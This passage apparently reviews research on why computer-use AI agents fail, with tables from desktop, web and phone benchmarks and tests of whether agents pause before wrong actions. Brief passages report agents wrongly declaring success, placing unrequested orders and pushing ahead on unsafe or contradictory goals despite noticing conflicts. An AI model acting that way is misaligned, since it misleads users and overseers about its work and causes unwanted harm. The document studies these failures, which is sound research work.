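In one task, the agent files an expense claim for a conference trip. It must read the reimbursement policy, find the receipts in an email inbox, check them against bank records and look up an employee number in an old claim. One run submitted the form after 493 steps but earned a partial score of 0.76 because it got some travel allowance details wrong and left out some images.

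The benchmark's designers read runs from every model they tested and describe five ways agents fail. They give no counts, so the list doesn't show which is most common.

Some failures come from missing or losing information. In a purchasing task, a new chat message overrode an earlier rule while the agent was working on another request, and the agent failed to update its plan. Other failures come from timing. On a booking site, a pop-up kept moving while the agent was thinking, so the agent clicked where the close button had been. This would count as a grounding error under the definitions above, but the agent had read the screenshot correctly, so better vision would not fix it.

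The third cause of failure is weak knowledge of a specialised field. For example, an agent rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing produced a plausible part with the wrong geometry. Agents also skip checks, or notice a problem and submit the work anyway. Over hundreds of steps, they forget details they read near the beginning.

The appendix of *OSWORLD 2.0* complicates its conclusion that these failures "are not about basic GUI control or coding". GPT-5.5 labelled 108 runs by each of four models, working from written reports on the runs, and people then verified the labels. A run could have several labels at once:

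| Label, as a share of each model's 108 runs | MiniMax M3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble reading or using the visible interface | 61.1% | 52.8% | 46.3% | 20.4% |
| Drifted from the plan or goal | 81.5% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Repeated attempts at recovery | 95.4% | 81.5% | 90.7% | 56.5% |
| Stopped early or wrongly declared success | 75.0% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 83.3% |
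| Final result not exactly as specified | 95.4% | 89.8% | 84.3% | 85.2% |
| Made meaningful use of the visible interface | 67.6% | 69.4% | 80.6% | 26.9% |

For three of these models, about half or more of the runs included some trouble with the interface. This shows that the models tested were far from mastering basic control, though it doesn't outright contradict the designers' conclusion, because a problem can occur in a run without deciding its outcome.

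The interface label covers wrong coordinates, mistaken elements, misread selections and missed feedback, so it combines grounding errors with perception errors. It also applies when the trouble led only to uncertainty. A run in which the agent was unsure about an icon and stopped to check could therefore get the same label as one in which it confidently clicked the wrong icon, even though that difference matters most for measuring how often agents act without hesitation.

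GPT-5.5's figure may be low mainly because it clicked less. It spent 78 percent of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, and only 29 of its 108 runs made meaningful use of the visible interface. It had interface trouble in 22 runs, and the ratio of 22 to 29 is 76 per hundred. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble in 50 runs and made meaningful use of the interface in 87, or 57 per hundred. These ratios are not true error rates, because the runs labeled with trouble need not be among those labeled with meaningful use.

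Scores by task type suggest that misreading the interface has a modest effect. On the 45 tasks that require visual precision, Claude Opus 4.7's partial score was 43.9, compared with 49.5 over all tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2 on the same 45, slightly above its average. However, many of these tasks involve drawings and images and have little to do with interface controls.

Of the tasks that a skilled person would finish in under half an hour, 44.4 percent were hard for agents and only 11.1 percent were easy. The benchmark's designers attribute this largely to problems with perception and interaction, such as the moving pop-up.

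*OSWORLD 2.0* also reports how agents divide their effort, but these percentages don't measure the causes of failure. Visual grounding, roughly the work of locating things on the screen, takes up 15.5 percent of activity, reasoning about how tools work 13.8 percent, and verification 9.8 percent. Recovery and repair together stay below 7 percent for every model. A high figure for visual grounding could mean that an agent struggles to find controls or that it looks carefully before clicking. The low figure for repair is more informative, because most of the runs contained mistakes that needed repair.

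*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) made longer tasks by joining two to four original OSWorld tasks into a chain. The best agent, GPT-5.5, completed 31 percent of the 347 chains. An AI judge assigned one main cause to each of 320 failed runs. It classed 60 percent as near misses, in which the agent produced roughly the right file but with a wrong value or format. In another 15 percent, the agent made scattered progress on several tasks, in 10 percent it got stuck on an early one, and in 8 percent it gave up on later ones.

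None of these categories concerns the interface. The run from the previous section in which an agent misread a chart menu and produced a chart without lines would probably count as a near miss, and so would a run in which the agent read every menu correctly but forgot which chart the user wanted. The judge worked from summaries and excerpts from the logs, so these two kinds of error would often be hard to tell apart.

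Siu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the chains. GPT-5.5 completed 15 percent of them when it received all the tasks in one prompt and 31 percent when it received the same tasks one at a time. The programs, their controls and the total number of steps allowed were the same. Difficult controls can't explain why completion doubled, so keeping track of several jobs at once probably accounts for a good part of the failures. Two other models also did better with one task at a time, although Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. The comparison slightly favours separate tasks, because each was scored before a later one could disturb its result.

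The share of failures that come from misreading the interface also depends on the agent. In *DSAgentBench*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 15 agents the same 275 data-science tasks on a desktop adapted from OSWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7 percent of the tasks, while every open-source agent completed less than 1 percent. The researchers list desktop grounding, tool coordination and multi-step reasoning among the open-source agents' frequent failures. Because weak agents fail almost every task, percentages based on the pooled failures from such a test will mostly describe the weak agents.

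### A smaller share or a lower rate?

A drop in the share of failures caused by interface errors doesn't show that agents make fewer of these errors per click. The following numbers are invented. In each row, a click has a fixed chance of missing badly enough to ruin the run, and other mistakes can also ruin it.

| Invented case | Clicks per run | Chance that a click ruins the run | Runs in 100 ruined by a click | Runs in 100 ruined only by other mistakes | Share of failures involving a ruinous click |
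|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older agent, short tasks | 20 | 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Same agent, long tasks | 100 | 0.5% | 39 | 55 | 41% |
| Better agent, short tasks | 20 | 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 67% |

The older agent clicks as accurately on long tasks as on short ones. Bad clicks ruin about four times as many runs on the long tasks, but the share of failures they cause falls from 67 to 41 percent because other mistakes increase even more. The better agent makes a fifth as many clicks that ruin a run, but they still cause 67 percent of its failures because its other mistakes have fallen by about as much.

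Between 2024 and 2026, the tasks in these studies got longer, the agents got better, and researchers moved from counting runs that contained a bad click to identifying the main problem. The change from "more than 75 percent" to "not about basic GUI control" is therefore weak evidence of how far the error rate fell.

The evidence is better on the original tasks, where failures caused by missed clicks have almost certainly fallen. In 2024, even the best agents failed about 88 tasks in 100. If the sample that Xie and colleagues took was typical, about 66 of those failures contained a missed click. If the miss ruined the run in only a quarter of those cases, that would still be 16 or 17 runs in 100, more than the 14 that Claude Fable 5 now fails on OSWorld-Verified for all reasons. The tasks have changed a little since then, and agents now get more steps to correct a miss, so part of the improvement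 may come from recovering after misses.

Single-click tests suggest that agents' clicks have also become more accurate. The best model in the 2025 error study of agents trained on recorded desktop work scored 60.8 percent on ScreenSpot-Pro, missing about 39 percent of targets. Claude Fable 5 misses about 13 percent, and GPT-6 Astra about 7 percent. These are per-click rates on one test, so they don't depend on task length.

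The OSWorld 2.0 labels are also compatible with a low error rate. If agents made one interface error in every 500 actions, 47 percent of 318-action runs would contain at least one, which is about the share labelled for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rate is probably higher, because the labeller was told to ignore single incidental mistakes and errors tend to cluster. But the same calculation for the 2024 agents, which took at most 15 steps per run, gives roughly one miss in every ten or eleven steps. Even allowing for the different labels, the rate has very likely fallen.

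The case is much weaker for misread controls. ScreenSpot-Pro names the control to find, so a model can score well without knowing what the control does. Xie and colleagues mention visual oversights without counting them, the 2025 error study describes missing knowledge through examples, and OSWorld 2.0 combines misreadings with missed clicks. The closest count is from *CUADebug*, which reports 36 perception errors in 204 failures, but some of those errors involve figures or text rather than controls. No earlier study used the same definition, so this count can't be compared with earlier results.

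## How much of web and mobile failure comes from misreading the interface?

Most of the desktop evidence comes from labels that people or AI models gave to failed runs. Researchers can also separate the causes of failure by doing one part of the agent's job for it and measuring how many more tasks it completes.

### When a person does the aiming

SeeAct, an early web agent built on GPT-4V, suits this kind of experiment because it works in two stages. GPT-4V first looks at the page and describes its next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The second stage matches that description to an element on the page. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) compares several automatic matching methods with "oracle grounding", in which a human annotator reads the description and picks the element it refers to.

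SeeAct completed 37.8 percent of 90 tasks on live websites (34 tasks) when its best automatic method chose the page elements, and 51.1 percent (46 tasks) when a person chose them. Having a person choose removed a net 12 of the 56 failures, or about a fifth, and left 44. With only 90 tasks, the true gain could easily be several percentage points larger or smaller.

The gap was wider on recorded pages from Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 web tasks with the actions people took to complete them. Here a step counts as correct only if the agent picks the recorded element and does the right thing to it:

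| How SeeAct found the element | Steps correct, new tasks | New websites | New subject areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an element with the text and type it described | 16.1% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Choice among labelled boxes drawn on the screenshot | 20.3% | 13.9% | 23.7% |
| Choice from a list of elements in text form | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Human annotator | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The human improved on the best automatic method by 20 to 32 points when scored per step on recorded pages, compared with 13 points when scored per task on live sites. Part of the reason may be that an agent can recover from a wrong click on a live site but not on a recorded page. Scoring on recorded pages also counts valid steps as wrong if they differ from the recorded route, which helps explain why even the human version got more than a third of the steps wrong.

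Some of the gap comes from how page elements were shortlisted, not from GPT-4V's vision. Mind2Web's test pages contain about 500 to 600 elements on average, so the best automatic method used a small model to shortlist 50 of them. GPT-4V could not choose the right element if the shortlist left it out.

Oracle grounding also corrects some misread controls but not others, depending on how the agent words its plan. The agent in the first section mistook the archive icon, a box, for the button that moves messages into folders. If it writes "click the box icon", the human clicks the box and the email ends up in the archive. If it writes "click the button that moves the message to a folder", the human clicks the folder icon, which corrects the misreading without anyone noticing. Misread controls could therefore account for some of the fifth of failures that the human removed, along with poor matching,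 and some of the 44 that remained, along with bad plans.

Zheng and colleagues also examined 100 errors from the method with labelled boxes, all at steps where GPT-4V had described the right action. In 46 of them, GPT-4V found the element but attached the wrong label to it. In the other 54, the target had no box or label, so the correct answer was "NA", but GPT-4V made up a label.

Those 54 cases are unusually direct evidence of acting without hesitation, because the model had an easy way to report that it could not find its target. But they don't give a rate, because the sample contains only errors and so leaves out every case in which GPT-4V correctly answered "NA".

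### Swapping in a better model

Later experiments mostly replaced the human with a stronger model. *MMBench-GUI* (2025), for example, reports that a stronger planner, with about the same grounding accuracy, raised task success by only 3.58 points, a 1.15-fold increase, which implies a starting rate of about 24 percent. It concludes that grounding was the main bottleneck. But when *ReGUIDE* (2025) kept GPT-4o as the planner and improved the grounding model, the gain over the other grounding models on new Mind2Web tasks was only 1.3 points.

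These results are compatible because swapping a component measures only the difference between the old one and the new one. The grounding models that *ReGUIDE* was compared with had already learned to locate controls, so there was less to gain from replacing them than from replacing a general model that could barely locate them. Neither experiment shows how many failures perfect grounding would remove.

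Some evidence suggests that models continued to match elements less accurately than a human. In *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* (2025), GPT-4o planned the actions and a small trained model located the elements. This pair picked the recorded element in 45.5 to 48.2 percent of steps on the three Mind2Web test sets. SeeAct, with an older planner and a human annotator locating the elements, had reached 66.4 to 72.8 percent. The comparison is rough because the human worked on only 30 tasks from each set and the planners phrase their descriptions differently.

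### Missed clicks and absent targets on the web

The failure analysis in *Fara-1.5* gives separate figures for clicks that miss their target and for cases where the agent intends to act on something that isn't on the screen. Fara-1.5 is a family of three web agents from Microsoft, with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, that work from screenshots and the page address. An AI judge marked every error it found in runs by these agents and by GPT-5.4 on three sets of tasks on live websites. The results table also has a category for claims that contradict the evidence on the screen, including misinterpretations of page content.

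| Benchmark | Error | Fara-1.5 4B | Fara-1.5 9B | Fara-1.5 27B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Click missed the intended target | 24.8% | 23.2% | 17.5% | 17.1% |
| | Intended target not on the screen | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| | Claim contradicted by the evidence | 34.5% | 32.1% | 26.8% | 11.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Click missed the intended target | 45.4% | 46.8% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
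| | Intended target not on the screen | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| | Claim contradicted by the evidence | 41.2% | 39.1% | 41.2% | 15.2% |
| WebTailBench | Click missed the intended target | 35.6% | 38.1% | 31.2% | 31.0% |
| | Intended target not on the screen | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.1% |
| | Claim contradicted by the evidence | 50.8% | 49.9% | 43.1% | 19.2% |

The percentages appear to be shares of the runs in which the judge found at least one error. GPT-5.4 completed 93.4 percent of the WebVoyager tasks, so the 72.2 percent that the same analysis gives for "incomplete task execution" could hardly be a share of all its runs. Like the desktop shares, these percentages are not error rates, and a missed click in a flawed run did not necessarily cause it to fail.

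Subject to those limits, missed clicks were still common in 2026, appearing in about a sixth to almost half of the flawed runs, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Errors involving targets that weren't there were much rarer. They hardly occurred with the Fara-1.5 agents, and in GPT-5.4's flawed runs missed clicks were four to seven times as common.

Oddly, the stronger model more often targeted something that wasn't on the screen. One possible reason is that the Fara-1.5 agents learned partly from examples that paired an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, where the correct response was to decline.

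Neither label covers a typical misread control. In the email example, the archive icon was on the screen and the agent's click landed on it, so the error was neither an absent target nor a miss. The judge might mark such a run under contradicted claims if the agent later reported that it had filed the email. But that label also covers wrong facts in an answer, such as a misreported price, and the analysis does not separate the two. The 150-run audit also had no category for misread buttons in its web runs.

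### Choosing the wrong item

Another recent study, *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), might seem at first to show that web agents now fail almost entirely by misreading pages. It tested agents on simulated versions of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps, where they had to shop, find tutorial videos and save places for a person wearing smart glasses. In the plain version of the test, the agents received a complete written request. In the other two, they had to work out part of the request from the wearer's video, which they received either in advance or while they worked.

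An AI judge named the earliest uncorrected error in each failed run, and a person labelled cases the judge could not settle. The published breakdown covers 604 failures by four models. Adding up their counts gives:

| Category | What went wrong | Written request | Video in advance | Video during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linking | Chose an item that conflicts with the request, or rejected a suitable one | 74 | 111 | 112 |
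| Intent | Settled on a target the request left open, or followed an outdated request | 0 | 103 | 91 |
| Perception | Acted on a detail that the wearer's video contradicts | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| State control | Made an invalid action, or found the right item but did not change the site accordingly | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| Verification | Made an observable error in completing the task, such as undoing a correct result | 1 | 2 | 3 |
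| Total | | 82 | 262 | 260 |

Linking accounts for 90.2 percent of the labelled failures with a written request, but it concerns products, videos and places rather than controls. An agent that adds a 16-ounce jar to the cart when the user wanted 12 ounces has made a linking error, even if it understood the search box, the quantity field and the "Add to cart" button. It may have misread the listing, or read the size correctly and ignored it.

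The perception category doesn't show how often agents misread the interface either, because it concerns the wearer's video. It is zero under "Written request" because there was no video to misread. A misread button would most likely be counted under state control, which accounts for 41 of the 604 failures (7 percent) and includes many other mistakes.

This low figure probably wouldn't carry over to ordinary websites. The agents received the accessibility tree along with the screenshot and picked elements by their number in the tree, so they rarely had to aim at coordinates or guess what an unnamed icon meant. The simulated sites also reproduced only the functions needed for the tasks.

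The 90.2 percent figure is uncertain because 48 of the four models' 130 failures on tasks with a written request have no label. If none of the 48 were linking errors, the share would drop to 57 percent. The pooled results also depend heavily on which models are included. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model, used all 20 of its steps in every run of the main comparison, and all 598 of its labelled failures were classified as state control. Adding its failures and those of two other models makes state control the largest category, with 649 of 1,263 failures.

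Chen and colleagues also show that agents can act on an ambiguous request without resolving it and still get the correct result. In one task, the wearer asked for the candy right next to a blue bag, but there was a different candy on each side. GPT-6.1 Terra asked which one the wearer meant. Three other agents added the correct candy without asking, and all four passed. In 69 of 78 successful runs that the researchers checked, the agent made its final choice while at least two readings of the request still led to different items. These agents passed because the tests only examine the result. The ambiguity was in the requests, so the runs are not evidence about misread controls.

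### The same task in a different phone app

Phones make it easier to isolate the effect of the interface, because many apps do the same job. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same task in different apps, such as setting an alarm for 6 PM in several clock apps with different layouts and labels. The study covered 100 kinds of task and 52 Android apps, 11 of them from AndroidWorld. The researchers kept a pairing of task and app only if a person could complete the task with the same taps, swipes and typing available to the agent.

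The average success rate of 11 agents fell from 38.7 percent in the AndroidWorld apps to 27.3 percent in the new apps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell much further on the tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, from 81.1 to 52.1 percent.

We can use these figures to estimate how many failures depended on the app. Gemini failed about 48 of every 100 inherited tasks in the new apps. At its old failure rate it would have failed 19, so the other 29, or about 60 percent of the failures, came with the change of app. The same calculation for the 11-agent average gives only 16 percent, because most of the agents already failed more than half the time in the familiar apps. As on the desktop, the share of failures linked to the interface depends a lot on how good the agent is at everything else.

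Some of those extra failures had causes other than misreading. A new app can need more steps or have a function deeper in its menus, and some agents may have trained on the AndroidWorld apps. The estimate also excludes any control that an agent misread equally often in the old and new apps.

Tran and colleagues then tried the reverse of the SeeAct experiment. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a short list of steps from the instruction alone, and gave this plan to five other agents. If poor high-level planning caused most failures, the plan should have helped considerably. Success rose by 3.2 points in five app categories and fell by 3.5 points in the other five. Even in the categories that improved, the gap between familiar and new apps did not close.

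This suggests that the agents mostly knew what to do in general but had trouble doing it in the app itself. But it's weak evidence against planning errors, since a plan written without seeing the app can't help an agent decide which menu to try next, and some of the plans may have been wrong.

The study also includes a modern version of the grounding swap. For two planners, a specialised model took over the choice of coordinates:

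| Planner and tasks | Original apps, alone | With separate grounding model | New apps, alone | With separate grounding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, AndroidWorld tasks | 60.4% | 66.2% | 41.8% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.1, newly written tasks | 66.6% | 70.4% | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, AndroidWorld tasks | 81.1% | 73.8% | 52.1% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, newly written tasks | 79.0% | 82.0% | 58.9% | 54.7% |

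When a specialised model took over the aiming, GPT-5.1 did better in all four comparisons, by 1 to 9 points, while Gemini did better in two and worse in two. The specialised model also misses sometimes, so these comparisons can't be used to measure what near-perfect aim would have added, as SeeAct's test with a human annotator can.

### Who labels the phone failures?

The labels in the same study are much less informative than the experiments. Two AI judges sorted 4,529 failed runs from five of the app categories. For almost every agent, Gemini blamed planning for most failures, while Qwen blamed grounding and execution. People labelled 559 of the runs to check. Gemini matched their label in 45.1 percent of cases and Qwen in 36.4 percent, with kappas of 0.28 and 0.13. (Kappa, as before, measures agreement beyond chance.)

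These labels don't show whether phone agents mainly plan badly or mainly mishandle the interface. Even the human labels are only a rough reference, because only one person labelled each run and different people covered different kinds of app. The judges do agree that interface trouble makes up more of the failures in new apps. The share of failures that Gemini attributes to execution problems rises from 11.3 to 18.3 percent, and the share that Qwen attributes to grounding rises from 42.2 to 46.7 percent.

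The AI judge in *MobileWeave* (2026) did better than Tran and colleagues' judges. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, read the screenshots, written responses and actions from each failed run, along with the benchmark's verdict. On a sample of 50 failures, it agreed with two human labellers 94 and 96 percent of the time, while the labellers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. The sample is small, but the difference between the two studies is far too large to be chance. It could come from the newer model or from categories that are easier to tell apart.

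Good agreement does not help much here, though, because one of the five categories, "visual grounding failure", covers both a tap that lands beside the right icon and a tap on the wrong icon. In both cases the agent "fails to locate or interact with the correct UI element". *MobileWeave* separates these from cases where the agent knows which function it needs but can't find the way to it, such as a setting three menus deep.

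The five categories come from *MobileBench-OL* (2026), which tests agents in Chinese phone apps and labels each run by its first error. In one example, the agent had to find a popular coffee shop in the map app Amap, plan a route there by public transport, save the route to favourites and view it there. The agent tapped "Start Navigation" and never saved the route.

*MobileBench-OL* calls this a reasoning and planning failure. That label is right if the agent forgot about saving or decided that it didn't matter. But if the agent believed that "Start Navigation" would open the saved route, it misread the control. Only the agent's written reasoning could show which happened.

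In *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), annotators record a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning names the right target and the action then misses it. If the agent meant a different target, they label the failure either "cognitive failure" or "visual state misunderstanding". Counting misread controls requires this distinction, but "visual state misunderstanding" also covers other mistakes about the screen.

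Its fourth category, "hidden operation blindness", covers failures to work out which operations are possible. This is particularly relevant to phones, where many apps put functions behind gestures, such as a delete option that appears only after a long press. The agent can't misread a control that isn't on the screen. It lacks knowledge of the app, so a sharper screenshot would not help.

Other schemes make either problem hard to find. *MemGUI-Agent* (2026) assigns each failed phone run one main cause and has a category for missing knowledge of an app, but none for misreading the screen. The missing-knowledge category would probably include both runs where the agent didn't know what an icon meant and runs where it didn't know a gesture.

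### What users report

Small buttons and unlabelled icons come up more often in users' accounts than in the failure counts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind *CUADebug*, searched Reddit for posts about computer-use agents for *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*. They reviewed 1,850 posts, kept 221 that described unwanted consequences, and then interviewed 14 users.

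One interviewee repeatedly asked an agent to open the Edge browser, and it opened Feishu, a workplace app with a similar icon. The agent may well have mistaken one icon for the other. But a click aimed at Edge that landed on Feishu would have looked the same to the user, and the interviewee had no trajectory to check.

A Reddit user reported that an agent had accidentally ordered two items without telling them. The cause is unclear from the report. The agent may have misread a quantity field, clicked twice, or placed the order again because it missed the first confirmation. The user had no chance to stop the purchase before it cost them money.

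In the clearest account of trouble with icons, an interviewee tried an agent on a car's settings screen that had no text. The agent did not recognize the heated-seat symbol and could not tell the driver's seat from the passenger's. The same interviewee described an agent struggling with a music app's user agreement checkbox, which had no text beside it. Another interviewee found that accuracy dropped as buttons got smaller.

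Some reports point to causes other than misreading the screen. One agent took about five seconds per response, so buttons that appeared for only a few seconds were gone before it could click them. One Reddit user complained that an agent would announce a move to (637, 20) but go to (1274, 40). Both numbers are doubled, which suggests that the software around the model scaled the coordinates wrongly for the display. In that case, the model may have read the screen correctly and chosen the right coordinates.

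These reports help identify what can go wrong, but they give no error rates. The search terms included "mistake" and "fault", people seldom post about routine successes, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents attempted.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded whole runs in which 20 people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent, 10 set by the researchers and 10 they chose themselves. Participants could pause the agent, take over and hand control back. They took an average of 1.6 of the 8.7 steps on the set tasks and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps on their own.

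Participants gave several reasons for stepping in. Sometimes the agent chose the wrong element or acted too early, as when it selected a location filter before it had finished searching for the product. Sometimes it kept repeating an action that did nothing. Dropdown menus, CAPTCHAs and changing layouts also caused trouble. Participants also stepped in when the agent had made no interface error but had overlooked a price limit, or when they had only just realized that they cared about the brand.

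Guo and colleagues don't count how often each reason applied. Even if they did, intervention counts would not measure how often the agent erred, because people supervise so differently. One group of participants rarely stepped in, another stepped in often, and a third mostly waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. The same wrong click could therefore lead one user to intervene and not another. Some people also took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they could not undo.

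In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on 38 difficult tasks. They then repeated the 26 that had not fully succeeded, this time with a person who could edit the agent's plan, give it instructions or mark places on the screenshot. Seventeen became complete successes and another six became partial ones, with about two interventions per task.

Among other recurring problems, the agent confused locations in crowded interfaces and misinterpreted intermediate screens. People may therefore have rescued some of the runs by pointing at the right control, but they could also correct plans, so the result does not show how many failures came from misreading alone. Some runs might also have succeeded on a second attempt without a diagnosis, as a few did in the *CUADebug* reruns.

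## How often do agents ask or pause before a wrong action?

None of the failure analyses described so far counts how often agents hesitated before acting on a misread control. Other studies have put agents in situations where they should stop, look closer or ask, and in most of these tests the agents usually went ahead. But in most cases the agents should have doubted the user's request, and only a few of the tests come close to measuring whether agents doubt their reading of a control.

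### The fraction to measure

Take all the wrong actions an agent made on misread controls. Some of them followed a stated doubt, an exploratory action or a clarification request. The no-hesitation fraction is the share that followed none of these:

no-hesitation fraction = (wrong actions on misread controls with no hesitation beforehand) ÷ (all wrong actions on misread controls)

The fraction of wrong actions that agents take without recording any doubt is hard to interpret alone, because they probably record no doubt before most of their correct actions either. A fraction of 80 percent could mean that agents miss signs that they have misread a control, or only that they seldom write down doubts about anything. Calculating the same fraction for correct actions would help distinguish the two.

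The counts below are invented. Each agent takes 1,000 actions on controls, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong because the agent misread the control.

| Invented agent | Wrong actions without hesitation | Correct actions without hesitation | Error rate after hesitating | Error rate without hesitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 (80%) | 931 of 950 (98%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 40 of 971 (4%) |
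| B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 760 of 950 (80%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| C | 10 of 50 (20%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

Agents A and B have the same no-hesitation fraction, but only A's hesitation helps a user find errors. A is about eight times as likely to be wrong when it hesitates as when it doesn't, so its hesitations are worth checking. B hesitates as often over controls it has read correctly as over those it has misread. Agent C looks far more careful than either because it hesitates over four actions in five, but its hesitation is no better than B's at identifying errors.

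The fraction also leaves out misreadings that the agent corrected after hesitating. If an agent at first misreads 100 controls, hesitates over 60 of them, and corrects itself in 50 of those cases, it takes 50 wrong actions, 40 of them without hesitation. The fraction is again 80 percent, although the agent hesitated over most of its misreadings. The 50 corrected cases would be among the correct actions that followed a hesitation. Agent A has only 19 of those, so its checking prevented at most 19 errors.

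Annotators would therefore have to read both successful and failed runs, and they would need a rule for which doubts count. A doubt about the wording of an email, for example, shouldn't count as hesitation over the "Send" button. The labels in *CUADebug* and *OSWORLD 2.0* don't record enough to calculate the fraction.

### When the instruction doesn't match the screen

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. It takes screenshots, instructions and correct actions from three existing datasets, and uses AI models to rewrite instructions so that an agent should no longer carry them out. Two trained annotators checked the results. The agent sees one screen and chooses one action, and the right choice is to stop and report the problem.

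In 1,122 cases, the instruction contradicts itself, for instance by asking the agent to click a delete button to save a file, so the agent should doubt the instruction. In another 1,174, the instruction conflicts with the screen, for instance by asking for the red button when every visible button is blue. These cases come closer to requiring doubt about a control, because the agent has to notice that the button it is about to click is not the one the user described.

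Across the ten models tested, the average agent stopped in about 5 percent of the screen conflicts and went ahead in about 74 percent. "Went ahead" means that it took the same type of action as the original, feasible instruction required. The table gives five of the models, with and without a prompt telling them to check first whether the instruction makes sense and fits the screen:

| Model | Stopped at a screen conflict | Went ahead | Stopped, with the prompt | Went ahead, with the prompt | Right action on feasible instructions, without and with the prompt |
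|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 74.4% | 48.4% | 35.4% | 76.2%, 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.5% | 70.5% | 42.2% | 32.1% | 69.7%, 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 7.4% | 66.6% | 36.6% | 49.7% | 77.4%, 76.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.0% | 77.2% | 23.6% | 64.2% | 77.6%, 77.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI | 0.2% | 82.6% | 0.8% | 82.6% | 84.2%, 84.2% |

One added prompt raised GPT-5's rate of stopping from 1 to 48 percent without worsening its performance on feasible instructions. The model could evidently detect many of these conflicts but did not stop for them by default. AgentCPM-GUI, a smaller model specialised in operating interfaces, had the best score on feasible instructions but almost never stopped, with or without the prompt.

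The results on feasible instructions nearly provide the comparison with correct actions. GPT-5's score on them did not change, so its new stops seem to have occurred mainly on the conflicts, just as agent A hesitates mainly before its errors. But Huang and colleagues don't report how often agents stopped on feasible instructions, and some new stops there could have replaced wrong actions without changing the score.

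These percentages don't measure how often agents acted without hesitating, for two reasons. First, some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. Huang and colleagues call this "awareness-action mismatch" but don't count how often it happened. Such a run includes a hesitation under the definition in the first section, even though the doubt didn't change the agent's action. Second, the scoring gives no credit for exploring. GPT-5 neither stopped nor went ahead in about 24 percent of the screen conflicts, and that group could include runs in which the agent scrolled down to look for the red button and was marked as failing.

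The percentages also don't show how many controls the agents misread. An agent that clicks a blue button when asked for a red one may have mistaken its colour, seen that it was blue and clicked it anyway, or never compared the two.

Huang and colleagues also tested controls alone, using part of an existing benchmark, VenusBench-GD. Models have to point at a described target, and should decline if the screen does not contain it or the description is ambiguous. Qwen3-VL-32B got these cases right 13 percent of the time, Qwen3-VL-8B 19 percent and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 27 percent. These models rarely declined to point, but without their written reasoning, we can't tell how many of the wrong answers came with a stated doubt.

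A model's internal state can contain information about a conflict even when its trajectory shows no doubt. Huang and colleagues found that models' internal activations differ consistently between feasible and conflicting instructions. They then built ConflictGuard, which pushes a model towards stopping when its activations resemble those for a conflict. Together with a checking prompt, ConflictGuard raised Qwen3-VL-32B's rate of stopping at screen conflicts from 7 to 71 percent, while performance on feasible instructions fell by one point.

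Most of these results come from single screens. A small test with longer runs gave Qwen3-VL-8B 50 tasks in which the conflict appeared only after several steps, such as a target missing from the page the agent had to reach. The model stopped correctly in one task (2 percent) without the checking prompt and in six (12 percent) with it. On single screens, it had stopped in 13 percent of the screen conflicts without the prompt. Agents may be less likely to stop once a task is under way, though 50 tasks are too few to be sure.

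### When the goal itself is doubtful

A better-known figure for how seldom agents stop is 80.8 percent, from *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks on which a careful assistant would pause. The figure is the average share of tasks in which the models showed "blind goal-directedness", meaning that they set out to pursue the goal regardless of whether it was feasible, safe or sensible in context. An AI judge decided this from each trajectory and agreed with human annotators 93.75 percent of the time.

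The judge also recorded whether the agent fully carried out the undesired plan, which happened in 41.3 percent of tasks:

| Type of task | What the agent should have doubted | Pursued the goal blindly | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request that becomes harmful in context | The goal, given what is on the screen | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous or incomplete request | The instruction | 74.0% | 42.6% |
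| Contradictory or impossible request | The goal | 87.4% | 28.9% |

The gap between the last two columns comes mostly from agents failing to complete tasks, not from hesitation. Nearly half of the contradictory or impossible requests cannot be completed, and weak models often fail to finish what they start. Qwen2.5-VL-7B pursued the goal blindly in 84 percent of tasks but carried out only 21 percent, so it would look like one of the more cautious agents if judged only by the harm done.

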